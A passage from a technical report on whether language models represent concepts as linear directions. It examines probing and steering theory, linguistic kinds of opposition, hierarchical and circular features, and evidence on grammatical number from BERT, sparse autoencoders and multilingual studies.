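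The second reason concerns contexts that do settle gender. After a context that requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero. Softmax can approach zero but never reach it, so training can always reduce the error a little by making the dot products larger. If f₁ and f₀ are the hidden states of contexts that require a female and a male word, and v is the difference for one word pair, this part of the error is

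exp(−v · f₁) + exp(v · f₀).

This is essentially logistic regression on classes that a flat boundary separates perfectly. As v grows, it turns towards the maximum-margin direction, wherever it started. Every gender pair has the same two hidden states to separate, so they all end up with the same direction.

Jiang and colleagues prove this only for fixed hidden states and this part of the error. If the hidden states also change during training, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, then f₁ − f₀ also lines up with v. The probe and steering directions would then be the same, which may be why the ordinary dot product worked as well as it did on Llama-2.

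In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 or more. The concepts depended on one another in random ways, so the strict condition behind the first reason is apparently not necessary. Directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular even when the concepts were dependent, so a right angle between two directions is poor evidence that a model treats the concepts as unrelated.

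The evidence from a real model is weaker. Jiang and colleagues averaged the difference in Llama-2-7B's final hidden states over 150 translated sentence pairs per language pair, taken from a collection of books. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with related word directions than with unrelated ones, but the similarities were well below those in the simulations. They regard this partial alignment as strong validation, which seems generous to me. The theory also assumes that concepts have two values, so it can't be used to determine whether a model represents a given feature that way.

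Other work emphasises how often words occur together. Lee and colleagues describe experiments on GPT-J and OLMo-7B in which country–capital pairs, which often appear together in the training text, had a linear representation, while rarer company–CEO pairs did not. These experiments used a looser definition of "linear" that allowed a matrix and an offset instead of one shared step. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the arrangement of broad and narrow categories from word co-occurrence, without requiring exactly perpendicular directions.

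### Extending the theory

The formal results apply only to the final hidden state, but researchers usually probe and steer earlier ones. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. In one 28-layer model, for example, probing and steering worked best at layer 15. Why this happens is an open problem, and what Park and colleagues proved does not justify a direction at layer 15.

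Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the geometry to earlier layers. They use the Jacobian J, a table of how much each entry of the final hidden state changes when we slightly change each entry of an earlier one. If H is the probability-weighted covariance from dual steering and β is a probe on the final hidden state, their steering direction at the earlier layer is

(JᵀHJ)⁻¹ Jᵀβ,

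with a small correction because the matrix has no exact inverse. They compared this with difference-of-means steering on three changes of verb form, adjusting both methods to have the same effect on the target. The median side effects of difference of means were 1.4 times as large on GPT-2 Small, 2.2 times on Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times on Qwen3-8B. It still had the smaller side effects in about 30% of cases, so the extra computation doesn't always pay off.

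The word pairs are also restricted to words that are single tokens. Llama-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own. Some single-token words are also pieces of other words. The French word "est", for example, is also a piece of "estuary" and "estrange", so the same vector is used for all of them. Park and colleagues could drop words like "princess" but had no way to correct for words like "est".

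*Frame Representation Hypothesis* (Valois, Souza et al., 2024) reports that, for most models, less than 1% of the entries in a large multilingual dictionary are single-token words. It represents a word as an ordered list of its token vectors and a concept as the average of such lists. The order matters because "ad" and "mit" make "admit" in one order and "mitad", Spanish for "half", in the other. For names such as "Babe Ruth", *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) instead fits a linear map from the name's hidden state at an earlier layer to the hidden state of its category, "baseball player", at a later one.

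Many concepts have no word pairs. For example, Nguyen and Leng (2025) observe in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that no single token makes "The earth is flat" untrue. They also consider word pairs ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" are playing cards as well as monarchs. Instead, they take the difference between the hidden states for each pair of contrasting prompts, scale it to length 1 so that every pair counts equally, and add up the results. If two pairs differ by (4, 0) and (0, 1), the difference of means points along (4, 1), while their method gives (1, 1).

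This makes the approach much more widely applicable, but it no longer tests whether a single direction exists. Nguyen and Leng assume that one does, defining a concept as a unit vector and assuming that the differences scatter around it. Their method still requires two opposing sides. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) drops that requirement too, for attributes that have no natural opposite, such as being an animal.

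## What does treating a feature as two-valued assume?

The theory in the previous section covers concepts with exactly two values. Treating a feature as two-valued involves at least six assumptions, and a feature can meet some of them while failing others. The table gives a possible violation of each.

| Assumption | Possible violation |
|---|---|
| The values exclude each other | "Sheep" can be singular or plural |
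| The values cover all cases | "Quickly" has no number |
| One value is the negative of the other | Singular and plural each add something of their own |
| Each class is uniform | "Not an animal" covers carpets, verbs and commas |
| The direction holds across contexts | The step from clean to dirty differs between kitchens and carpets |
| The midpoint means something | A fish scores halfway between a mammal and a bird |

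Researchers usually satisfy the first two assumptions by choosing their examples. If they leave out "sheep" and "quickly", every remaining word is either singular or plural, but they may later apply the probe to the omitted words. Logistic regression then fits those words into the same two classes, because its probabilities for singular and plural always add up to 1. Two separate probes, one for singular against everything else and one for plural against everything else, could both give "quickly" a low score and "sheep" a high one.

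Using a single direction also makes the third assumption, because anything that raises a word's plural score lowers its singular score by the same amount. This is a property of the probe, and the model may represent the two values quite differently.

### Three kinds of opposition

Linguists have a vocabulary for these differences. Nikolai Trubetzkoy developed it for phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, in a book that appeared in 1939. Dresher (2019), in *Contributions of N. S. Trubetzkoy to Phonological Theory*, describes three kinds of opposition:

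- In a **privative** opposition, one member carries a mark and the other lacks it. German "b" has voicing (vibration of the vocal cords) and "p" does not.
- In an **equipollent** opposition, neither member is the other plus or minus something. The lips produce "p" and the tongue produces "t".
- In a **gradual** opposition, the members have different degrees of one property. The German vowels "i", "ü" and "u" form a series with "ü" in the middle.

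The same idea extends to grammar. *Current Approaches to Phonological Theory* describes pairs of grammatical categories in which one member signals a concept and the other does not. English number appears to work this way in writing, since "dogs" has an ending and "dog" has none, but a model may represent number differently.

Trubetzkoy's main insight was that two sounds don't by themselves determine what type of opposition they form. "P" and "b" differ in both muscular tension and voicing. If a language uses only voicing to tell words apart, "b" is the marked member. If it uses only tension, "p" is marked. If it uses both, neither is marked and the opposition is equipollent. The vowels "i", "ü" and "u" form a gradual series in German, but in Polabian, an extinct Slavic language, "ü" is "i" with rounding added, and in Finnish, "u" is "ü" with backness added. The evidence for these differences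 is how the vowels behave, such as which of them merge in certain positions. Dresher stresses that the differences don't come from how the vowels sound.

Comparing two sounds in isolation is even less informative when they differ in several ways, as most pairs do. Dresher (2009), in *Contrast in structuralist phonology*, gives the example of German "r" and "ng", which differ in whether air passes through the nose, whether the mouth is fully closed, and where the tongue is. We can't tell from this pair alone which of these differences is the relevant contrast.

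Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's close collaborator, later came to treat every opposition as binary and privative, and linguists gradually stopped using the other two kinds.

### Why two classes are not enough

Subtracting one class average from another runs into the same problem. Let b be the position of a noun that carries no information about number. If number is privative and plural is the marked value, singular nouns sit at b and plural nouns at b + p. The difference of means is

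(b + p) − b = p.

If number is equipollent, singular nouns have a mark s of their own and sit at b + s. The difference is then

(b + p) − (b + s) = p − s.

Both cases give one vector, and we can't tell from that vector whether it is a p or a p − s. Adding more singular and plural nouns would only make the estimate of the same vector more precise. Discriminant analysis and logistic regression don't help, because they also use data from only the two classes.

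Averaging a third class of words, those without grammatical number, would resolve this by locating b. In the report's first worked example, singular nouns averaged (1, 2) and plural nouns (4, 3), which gave the direction (3, 1). The table shows how the interpretation changes with the third class's average.

| Numberless average | Singular mark | Plural mark | Type of opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
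| (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | Privative, plural marked |
| (4, 3) | (−3, −1) | (0, 0) | Privative, singular marked |
| (2, 4) | (−1, −2) | (2, −1) | Equipollent, marks perpendicular |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (−1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | Equipollent, marks exact opposites |
| (−2, 1) | (3, 1) | (6, 2) | Gradual |

The plural mark minus the singular mark is (3, 1) in every row. The two marks are negatives of each other only in the fourth row, where the numberless words happen to be midway between the singular and plural words.

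The numberless class has to match the nouns in everything except number. Suppose we used adverbs such as "quickly", and nouns differed from adverbs by a vector n. We would then measure the singular mark as s + n and the plural mark as p + n. Even if singular nouns had no mark, they would appear to have the mark n, and a privative opposition would look equipollent. "Rice" is closer to the other nouns, but it takes singular verbs, so it may not be numberless.

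The model's output step has no natural zero point either. If we add the same vector to every unembedding vector, every word's score changes by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. So we can place zero at "dog", at "dogs" or anywhere else. As in Trubetzkoy's theory, we can tell which member of the pair is marked only from the rest of the system.

### Features with a length

Park and colleagues take up this problem in their later paper on categories and hierarchies, where they distinguish two kinds of two-valued variable. A binary feature indicates whether an attribute is present, such as animal or not animal. A binary contrast is between two named attributes, such as mammal and bird. In Trubetzkoy's terms, the first is privative and the second is usually equipollent.

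They also set a stricter standard for a feature's direction. Steering towards "animal" should make animal words more likely, but it should not change the relative odds of "dog" and "sparrow", because both are animals. If it did, the direction would mix "animal" with a narrower concept.

This requirement leads to a theorem about the length of a feature. Let u be a direction of length 1 that meets the standard for an attribute w, and let g(y) be the unembedding vector of the word y, in coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. Then there is a positive number b_w and a choice of zero point for which

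u · g(y) = b_w if y has the attribute, and 0 if it does not.

The proof compares words two at a time. If "dog" scored 5 on the animal direction and "cat" scored 4, adding u to the hidden state would multiply the odds of "dog" over "cat" by about 2.7. The standard does not allow this, so all animal words must have the same score. By the same argument, all non-animal words must share a single score. Steering has to favour animal words, so their score must be higher. We can then shift the zero point so that the non-animal score is zero, and the gap between the two scores is b_w.

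The feature's vector, b_w u, has a definite length, while the contrasts in the earlier theory had only a direction. That length depends on a very strong version of the uniformity assumption, in which "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and "carpet", "quickly" and a comma are all equally far from being animals. Park and colleagues expect training to produce scores that scatter narrowly around the two values rather than match them exactly.

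A corollary then connects features to contrasts:

ℓ(mammal⇒bird) = ℓ(bird) − ℓ(mammal),

where ℓ is the vector of a feature or contrast. The lengths matter here, because doubling one of the two vectors would turn their difference in a new direction. The formula has the same form as p − s, so it works in only one direction. Two features determine their contrast, but many pairs of features have the same contrast.

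Subtraction also removes whatever the two features share. If animal is (2, 0, 0), mammal is (2, 1, 0) and bird is (2, 0, 1), then the contrast from mammal to bird is (0, −1, 1), which has no animal component. A fish and a stone are neither mammals nor birds, so both score zero on this contrast. Park and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy whose feature vectors exist, the vector for a broad category is perpendicular to any contrast between its subcategories.

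Researchers have also built contrasts this way in earlier layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* learns a separate vector for each parent category. To make a model complete "Paris is part of" with "Germany", it subtracts the vector for France and adds the one for Germany. On Llama-3.1-8B, these edits made the new category more probable than the old one in 67% of cases for places and 65% for people, but only 35% for research topics. They made the model identify Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

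### Three values and the midpoint

Park and colleagues represent a concept with several values as a polytope (a flat-sided shape) with one feature vector at each corner. Three values give a triangle, and four give a tetrahedron.

For a simple example, take mammal, bird and fish, leave out their shared animal component, and suppose that the remaining vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

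- mammal: (1, 0)
- bird: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fish: (−0.5, −0.87)

The contrast from bird to mammal is (1.5, −0.87), and the contrast from fish to mammal is (1.5, 0.87), so the two are 60 degrees apart. If we instead compare mammals with a class made up of equal numbers of birds and fish, that class's average is (−0.5, 0) and the direction to mammal is (1.5, 0), which is 30 degrees from each of the first two. We could reasonably label all three directions "mammal".

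The one-against-the-rest direction also depends on the mix of examples, because "not a mammal" covers different kinds of animals and its average depends partly on how the researcher sampled them. If 90% of the non-mammals are birds, their average moves to (−0.5, 0.69), and the direction comes within about 5 degrees of the bird-to-mammal direction.

The midpoint is just as ambiguous. On the contrast between mammal and bird, mammals score +1.5, birds score −1.5, and fish score zero. A researcher who looked only at this score might conclude that a fish is half mammal and half bird. But in the full plane, fish is 1.5 units from the midpoint and as far from mammal and bird as they are from each other. A truly intermediate case, like "ü" in Trubetzkoy's gradual series, would also score zero, and so would a word unrelated to animals if it sat at the centre of the triangle. We would need at least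 one more direction to tell these cases apart.

### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues tested their theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. They took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and kept those with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories.

For each category, they computed a vector from 70% of its words with a variant of discriminant analysis, then projected the other 30% onto it. They scaled the result so that the theory predicts 1 for words in the category and 0 for other words. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most noun categories, and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, which destroys any link between a word's vector and its meaning. The held-out words then averaged close to 0.

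This is good evidence that many categories have their own vector, which a contrast between two classes cannot show. But the zero point was the average of the whole vocabulary, so the animal vector represents how animal words differ from words in general, and it may include properties that animal words share with other nouns.

They also steered the model with contrasts between broad categories and measured the effect on narrower ones. The table shows changes in log-odds over all pairs of words from the two categories, with standard deviations.

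| Contrast used for steering | Effect on that contrast | Narrower contrast | Effect on narrower contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant ⇒ animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal ⇒ reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid ⇒ solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal ⇒ food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist ⇒ contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete ⇒ player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average effect on the narrower contrasts is close to zero, as the theory predicts, but the standard deviations are large. A change of 1.22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three, so steering towards "animal" changed the odds between many individual mammals and reptiles, even though the changes cancelled out on average.

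### Would random vectors look the same?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues make the strongest criticism of this work in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025). They argue that its results about right angles and polytopes are trivially true in spaces with so many dimensions. They report that both appear "practically everywhere", even where they should not, and that random data gives similar results.

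The triangle example shows why this is plausible. Three random vectors of equal length in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their tips form a nearly equilateral triangle, in which two contrasts that share a corner are about 60 degrees apart. This would happen even if the model had learned nothing about mammals, birds or fish. According to Lee and colleagues, the critics also showed that the change of coordinates can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not causally separable.

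Park and colleagues included controls for this kind of problem. For example, they predicted that the animal vector would be perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and animal vectors. The cosine similarity was close to zero, as predicted, but far from zero when they replaced "animal" with a randomly chosen category.

Lee and colleagues show that this comparison is much weaker than it looks. If m is the mammal vector and r is the vector of an unrelated category, m · r is close to zero in high dimensions, so

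(m − r) · r ≈ −r · r.

The cosine similarity has to be negative because r appears on both sides, and it is about −0.71 if the two vectors are equally long. The random category therefore fails the test whatever the model represents.

Another control is more convincing. The shuffled vectors at first produced the same right angles as the real ones, because every mammal word is also in the list of animal words and so contributes to both vectors. Park and colleagues then sampled 70% of the words separately for each category, so some mammal words no longer contributed to the animal vector. The right angles remained for the real vectors but disappeared for the shuffled ones, whose cosine similarity fell to about −0.2. The mammal words left out of the animal sample must therefore still share something with the animal words in it.

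So the objection seriously weakens right angles and polytopes as evidence, but it doesn't explain why held-out words score close to 1 on a vector computed without them. Animal words, for example, would not score high on a random vector.

Other evidence of hierarchy doesn't depend on right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* predicts that successive principal components divide a family of words into broad groups first and then into finer ones. It confirms this pattern in both word embeddings and language models.

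### Directions that change with the context

The same change can also have a different direction in each context. Some of the clearest evidence comes from image models. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) computed directions for changes such as two to three in 46 models, separately for images of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and spheres. They matched each image of a two with a similar image of a three, because exact contrast pairs don't exist for such images.

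The table shows how often a direction fitted the pairs better than chance, first within one kind of image and then across two kinds.

| Change | Same kind of image | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100% | 47% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 52% |
| Dry to wet | 98% | 18% |
| Ancient to modern | 100% | 82% |

A probe for "three" could therefore work perfectly on fingers and fail on digits. In one model trained only on labelled images, the average cosine similarity for the change from two to three was 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind of image, but at most 0.05 across kinds. In a model trained to match images with captions, it was higher, at 0.65 to 0.86 within a kind and 0.17 to 0.54 across kinds.

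Language models may have less of this problem, because the phrases "3 fingers" and "the digit 3" share a symbol, while the corresponding images have little in common. But they still have it to some degree. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* finds that, in the middle layers, information about categories occupies about 150 to 250 dimensions, which tend to differ between domains such as places and people. Within those dimensions, broad and narrow categories are arranged similarly across domains.

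### Features arranged in a circle

Some features don't fit on a line. Lee and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues, who found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles in their middle layers. A circle suits a repeating sequence because it puts Sunday next to Monday, while a line would put them at opposite ends.

Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. We can still compute a contrast from Monday to Thursday, and it gives these scores:

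| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.78 |

Saturday's score is exactly halfway between Monday's and Thursday's, although the days between them are Tuesday and Wednesday. The scores rise until Thursday and then fall, so they don't give the order of the days.

"The next day" has no single direction either. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday are nearly opposite, at 154 degrees apart. The seven steps average to exactly zero because together they lead back to the start. The model could move each day to the next by rotating the circle, but not by adding a fixed vector.

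Lee and colleagues treat circles as counterexamples to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a direction. They list other counterexamples, including a spiral for numbers in two-digit addition. These examples are compatible with the weaker claim that some features are directions.

A linear probe might not reveal the circle. Each day is a corner of a seven-sided shape, so a flat boundary can separate Saturday perfectly from the other six days. But along the line from the centre to Saturday, Sunday scores 0.62 and Wednesday scores −0.90, and labelling both "not Saturday" hides that difference.

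## Is singular versus plural a two-way feature in language models?

Grammatical number in English looks like a good candidate for a two-way feature. Nearly every noun is either singular or plural, and a verb usually has to agree with its subject, so researchers can test a model by comparing the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are". There is strong evidence that models represent number linearly, but much weaker evidence that singular and plural are mirror images of each other.

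### Reflecting a hidden state

The clearest early evidence comes from BERT, a model from 2018 that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, gave it sentences like "The author that the teacher admires is happy" with the main verb hidden. They then tried to reverse the subject's number inside the model, in four steps:

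1. Train a linear probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, and scale its direction to length 1. Call this b₁.
2. Erase b₁ from the hidden states, train a new probe on what is left, and call its direction b₂. Repeat this until there are k directions, all perpendicular to one another. Together they span the "number subspace".
3. Compute the coordinate of a hidden state h along each direction, λⱼ = h · bⱼ.
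4. Subtract α times each of these components: h̃ = h − α Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ.

Each coordinate changes from λ to (1 − α)λ, and the rest of the hidden state stays the same. Setting α to 1 makes the coordinates zero, and setting it to 2 reverses their signs, so 3 becomes −3.

BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention. When Hao and Linzen applied it to every word's hidden state at layer 8, BERT chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. If the intervention had only erased number, BERT would have chosen the wrong verb about half the time, so the intervention must have reversed the number in most sentences.

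The intervention had small side effects. Applying it to words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas intervening on a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. The main result also held for 25 other BERT models trained from different random starting points.

### What the reflection assumes

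Hao and Linzen assume that negating the coordinates that encode one grammatical number gives coordinates that encode the other. That would be true if singular and plural were equally far from zero on opposite sides. But their strongest effect came from α = 5, which multiplies each coordinate by −4, whereas a reflection would multiply it by −1.

Such a large step can also reverse a lopsided feature. Suppose that singular subjects are at −0.4 on a single number direction and plural subjects are at 1.6, with the boundary halfway between them at 0.6. A true reflection moves a singular subject to 0.4, which is still on the singular side. With α = 5, a singular subject moves to 1.6, where the plurals were, and a plural subject moves to −6.4, much further out than any ordinary singular. Both verbs change, even though the two original values were not symmetric around zero.

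Smaller values of α had weaker effects in the same direction. The experiment rules out a representation in which all singular subjects are exactly at zero, because multiplying zero by −4 would leave their verbs unchanged. However, a word without number would not necessarily be at zero on a probe's direction. The experiment therefore can't show whether the opposition is privative, meaning that only one of the two values is marked.

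The strongest effect also came from using eight directions rather than one, though BERT may represent number in fewer than eight dimensions. As in the earlier example with common and rare nouns, erasing one probe's direction can leave a difference between the class averages, and the next probe may then pick up more of that same difference.

More recent work gets by with one direction. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, start from pairs like "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". If h and h′ are the hidden states of the two sentences at the same position, they train a direction a of length 1 so that replacing h with

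h + (a · h′ − a · h)a

changes the model's choice of verb. This worked in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. A direction trained on one language also changed verbs in other languages, and the effect was larger when the languages had similar grammar.

This method moves each hidden state to the other sentence's actual coordinate, so it doesn't assume symmetry and can't test for it. The swap would work equally well if singular and plural were at −1 and 1 or at 0 and 2.

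### Nouns and verbs have different number directions

A singular-plural direction computed from nouns may differ from the one a model uses for verbs. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, trained separate number probes for nouns and verbs in BERT. The two directions were roughly opposite in the first six layers and mostly perpendicular in later ones. Spelling might explain the early pattern, since "-s" marks plural nouns ("dogs") but singular verbs ("sees").

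Erasing the noun directions from the subject made BERT much worse at subject-verb agreement, but erasing the verb directions there did no harm. The reverse was true at the verb's position. A probe trained on nouns and verbs together classified both as singular or plural almost perfectly, yet erasing the directions it found had little effect at the verb's position. A probe trained this way can therefore be accurate even when the model barely uses those directions to predict the verb's form.

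Lasri and colleagues also traced how information about number gets from the noun to the verb. Erasing it at the noun reduced accuracy only up to layer 8, and erasing it at the verb reduced accuracy only after layer 9. Most of the information reached the verb indirectly, through other words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they stopped the verb's position from drawing directly on the noun, but by up to 40 points when they stopped every word from doing so.

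### Plural features without singular ones

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for number with sparse autoencoders, which find features without labels. They studied three open models: Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They trained autoencoders on many parts of Pythia, but for the two larger models only on the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, without any context.

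To measure a feature's effect, they scored how strongly a model prefers singular verbs, using the log-odds of the singular form over the plural form for 367 pairs such as "goes" and "go". The score gives more weight to likely verbs and penalises interventions that change which verb the model produces rather than just its form.

They then took pairs of sentences that differ only in the number of one noun, such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". In the plural sentence, they set one feature of "dogs" to the value it has for "dog". The feature's singularising strength is

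(score of patched plural − score of plural) / (score of singular − score of plural).

A strength of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the plural sentence now gets the same score as the singular one. Pluralising strength measures the opposite change. The table shows both for the strongest feature in each model, with singularising strength first.

| Model | "The man in the park" | "The dog that the woman sees" | "The man that the dog" |
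|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.47 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.88 / 0.96 |

In the last column the next verb agrees with the second noun, so that is the noun they changed.

The middle column for Gemma can be read on a scale where the singular sentence scores +1 and the plural sentence scores −1. Removing the plural feature moves the plural sentence to +0.12, which makes the model slightly more likely to produce a singular verb than a plural one. Adding the feature to the singular sentence only lowers its score to +0.48, so a singular verb is still more likely. The pattern is reversed in Llama, where adding the feature has a larger effect than removing it.

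Across the three models, 15 embedding features had a strength above 0.2 in at least one kind of sentence. Of these, 14 were plural features, meaning they were more active on plural nouns. The exception was a singular feature in Llama, which passed the threshold in only one kind of sentence, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that all three models mainly use a privative representation, with singular as the default.

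Some of Pythia's mistakes fit this reading. After "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular, but the earlier plural noun interferes. It interferes more than the singular noun does in the reverse case, "The lawyer that the ministers". Solinsky and Pakhomov traced much of the interference to a feature that promotes plural verbs. When the first noun is plural, Pythia copies this feature onto every later word of the clause. Removing it from the last word made singular verbs more likely. The corresponding singular features had weaker effects.

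### Is singular really unmarked?

The difference between the two strengths is weaker evidence for this reading than the shortage of singular features. If the score depended linearly on each feature, adding a feature and removing it would change the score by the same amount, so the two strengths would be equal. Unequal strengths therefore show that the dependence isn't linear, which could be true whether or not the model marks singular.

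For sentences like "The dog that the woman sees", the singularising strengths of Pythia's eight features add up to 3.60, while their pluralising strengths add up to 0.79. Plural verbs seem to depend on several features at once, so removing any one of them has a large effect and adding one has little. This is consistent with the model using singular verbs by default. Llama's main feature is also a plural feature, but it doesn't show the same pattern.

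The shortage of singular features is harder to interpret because most sparse autoencoders allow only features with values of zero or more. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that such an autoencoder can't use one feature for both ends of an axis, so it has to use two opposite features or lose one end. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the same problem and notes that splitting two-way axes doubles the number of features they need.

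Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that if singular nouns had a mark of their own, a non-negative autoencoder should have needed a singular feature to represent it, and they found almost none. This seems at first to support their view, though they note that negative values do occur in practice.

There is another possibility, however. Suppose that words without number are at 0 on the number direction, singular nouns at −1 and plural nouns at +1, so that the opposition is perfectly symmetric. An autoencoder could represent this in at least two ways:

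| | Features for "dog" | Features for "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Separate number features | dog (0), singular (−1) | dog (0), plural (+1) |
| Singular built into the noun | dog (−1) | dog (−1), plural (+2) |

Both versions give the right positions, but the second uses one fewer feature for each singular noun. A sparse autoencoder is trained to reconstruct vectors from few features, so it may well learn the second version, especially if singular nouns are more common. We would then find a plural feature and no singular one, even though singular nouns are marked just as strongly as plural ones.

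Zhu and colleagues propose an autoencoder that keeps the features with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. In one of their examples, a single feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Across four models, including Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed hidden states more accurately than the standard versions at most levels of sparsity. Applying it to grammatical number would be useful, but the autoencoder could still encode "singular" as part of its noun features. A better test would compare singular nouns with similar words that have no number, as described in the previous section.

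Older work found a singular default without using autoencoders. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, studied an LSTM, a type of network common before current language models. They separated the effects of the input words from those of the network's intercepts, which are constants it adds regardless of the input. Using only the intercepts, the network chose the right verb about 99% of the time after singular subjects in phrases like "The boy near the cars", but at most 7% of the time after plural ones.

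The plural verb forms were more than five times as common in the training text, so the default did not simply follow frequency. Infinitives probably account for part of the plural count, since a form like "greet" is also the infinitive.

A model could fall back on singular when evidence is lacking and still have a separate unit for it. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (2019) reports that an LSTM had one unit that stored singular subjects and another that stored plural ones. Jumelet and colleagues were explaining the accuracies from that work, so the singular default they found seems to be in the same network.

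Solinsky and Pakhomov found two output features in Pythia's later stages, one that promotes singular verbs by default and another that promotes plural verbs. Plural subjects affected the verb mainly by suppressing the singular feature. The researchers also found singular features on nouns in longer sentences. So the evidence for a privative opposition is strongest for nouns when they enter the network, and weaker by the time the model chooses a verb.

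### Different plurals for people and objects

Pythia's plural features also differ in meaning. One is strongest on words for people and organisations, such as "workers", "women" and "companies". Another is strongest on objects, such as "lamps", "trucks" and "buckets". A third covers art, learning and religion, with words like "poets", "songs" and "churches".

This could affect any direction computed from two classes. If all the nouns refer to people, the difference of means will mostly reflect the first of these features, even when every pair is properly matched. The direction might work less well on nouns such as "lamp" and "truck". A mixture of nouns should give a more general direction.

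The larger models had fewer number features, and in each of them the same feature was strongest in all three kinds of sentence. This suggests that larger models may represent plural more uniformly, though three models are too few to establish a trend. The autoencoder may also have caused part of the split in Pythia. Solinsky and Pakhomov found groups of plural features that behaved almost identically, and they suspect that some of these should have been a single feature.

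### Languages with more than two numbers

Many languages have number values besides singular and plural. Arabic also has a dual, for exactly two. *The Arabic Noun System Generation* (2024) also distinguishes plurals for three to ten items from plurals for more than ten. The number of values varies within Arabic too. The table of pronouns in *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) has a dual for "you two", *antumā*, but none for "we two".

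Arabic also has nouns whose basic form refers to a group, usually of animals or plants. Speakers add an ending to refer to one member, so *shajar* means "trees" and *shajara* means "a tree". A model trained on Arabic therefore might not treat singular as the unmarked value for every noun.

A direction computed from singular and plural nouns also gives dual nouns a score, but that score is hard to interpret. In the report's first example, singular nouns averaged (1, 2), with a score of −5, and plural nouns averaged (4, 3), with a score of +5. If dual nouns averaged (2.5, 2.5), they would score 0, as if dual were halfway between singular and plural. If they averaged (3, 6), they would score +5, the same as plural nouns, even though the two averages would be more than three units apart in a direction that doesn't affect the score.

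Recent multilingual studies have mostly compared two values at a time. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained probes and sparse autoencoders on Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using text in 23 languages. For each grammatical concept, they picked the 32 features with the most influence on each language's probe and found that up to half were shared between languages. Changing a single feature often changed the grammar of a translation. But for number, they tested only singular against plural, in English, French, German and Turkish.

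Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that the same concept can have more values in some languages than in others. They also say that sparse features are generally best suited to two-way relations, so a search based on them might miss a more complex arrangement.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) covers far more languages and tests number agreement between subject and verb in 90 of them. It tests behaviour by checking whether a model gives a correct sentence a higher probability than an incorrect one. Each agreement test compares only two forms, even in a language with a dual, so passing would not show whether the model represents the dual as a kind of plural, as a point between singular and plural, or as something separate.

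Boguraev and colleagues discuss the dual, although Arabic was not among their 15 languages. They suggest that a number direction learned from English might transfer less well to Arabic because Arabic has a dual as well as a singular and plural. Their method could detect weaker transfer but could not show that the dual was part of how the model handles number. To find out, researchers would need to include dual nouns as a separate class and see where they lie relative to singular and plural nouns.

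## What does a female-versus-male direction capture?

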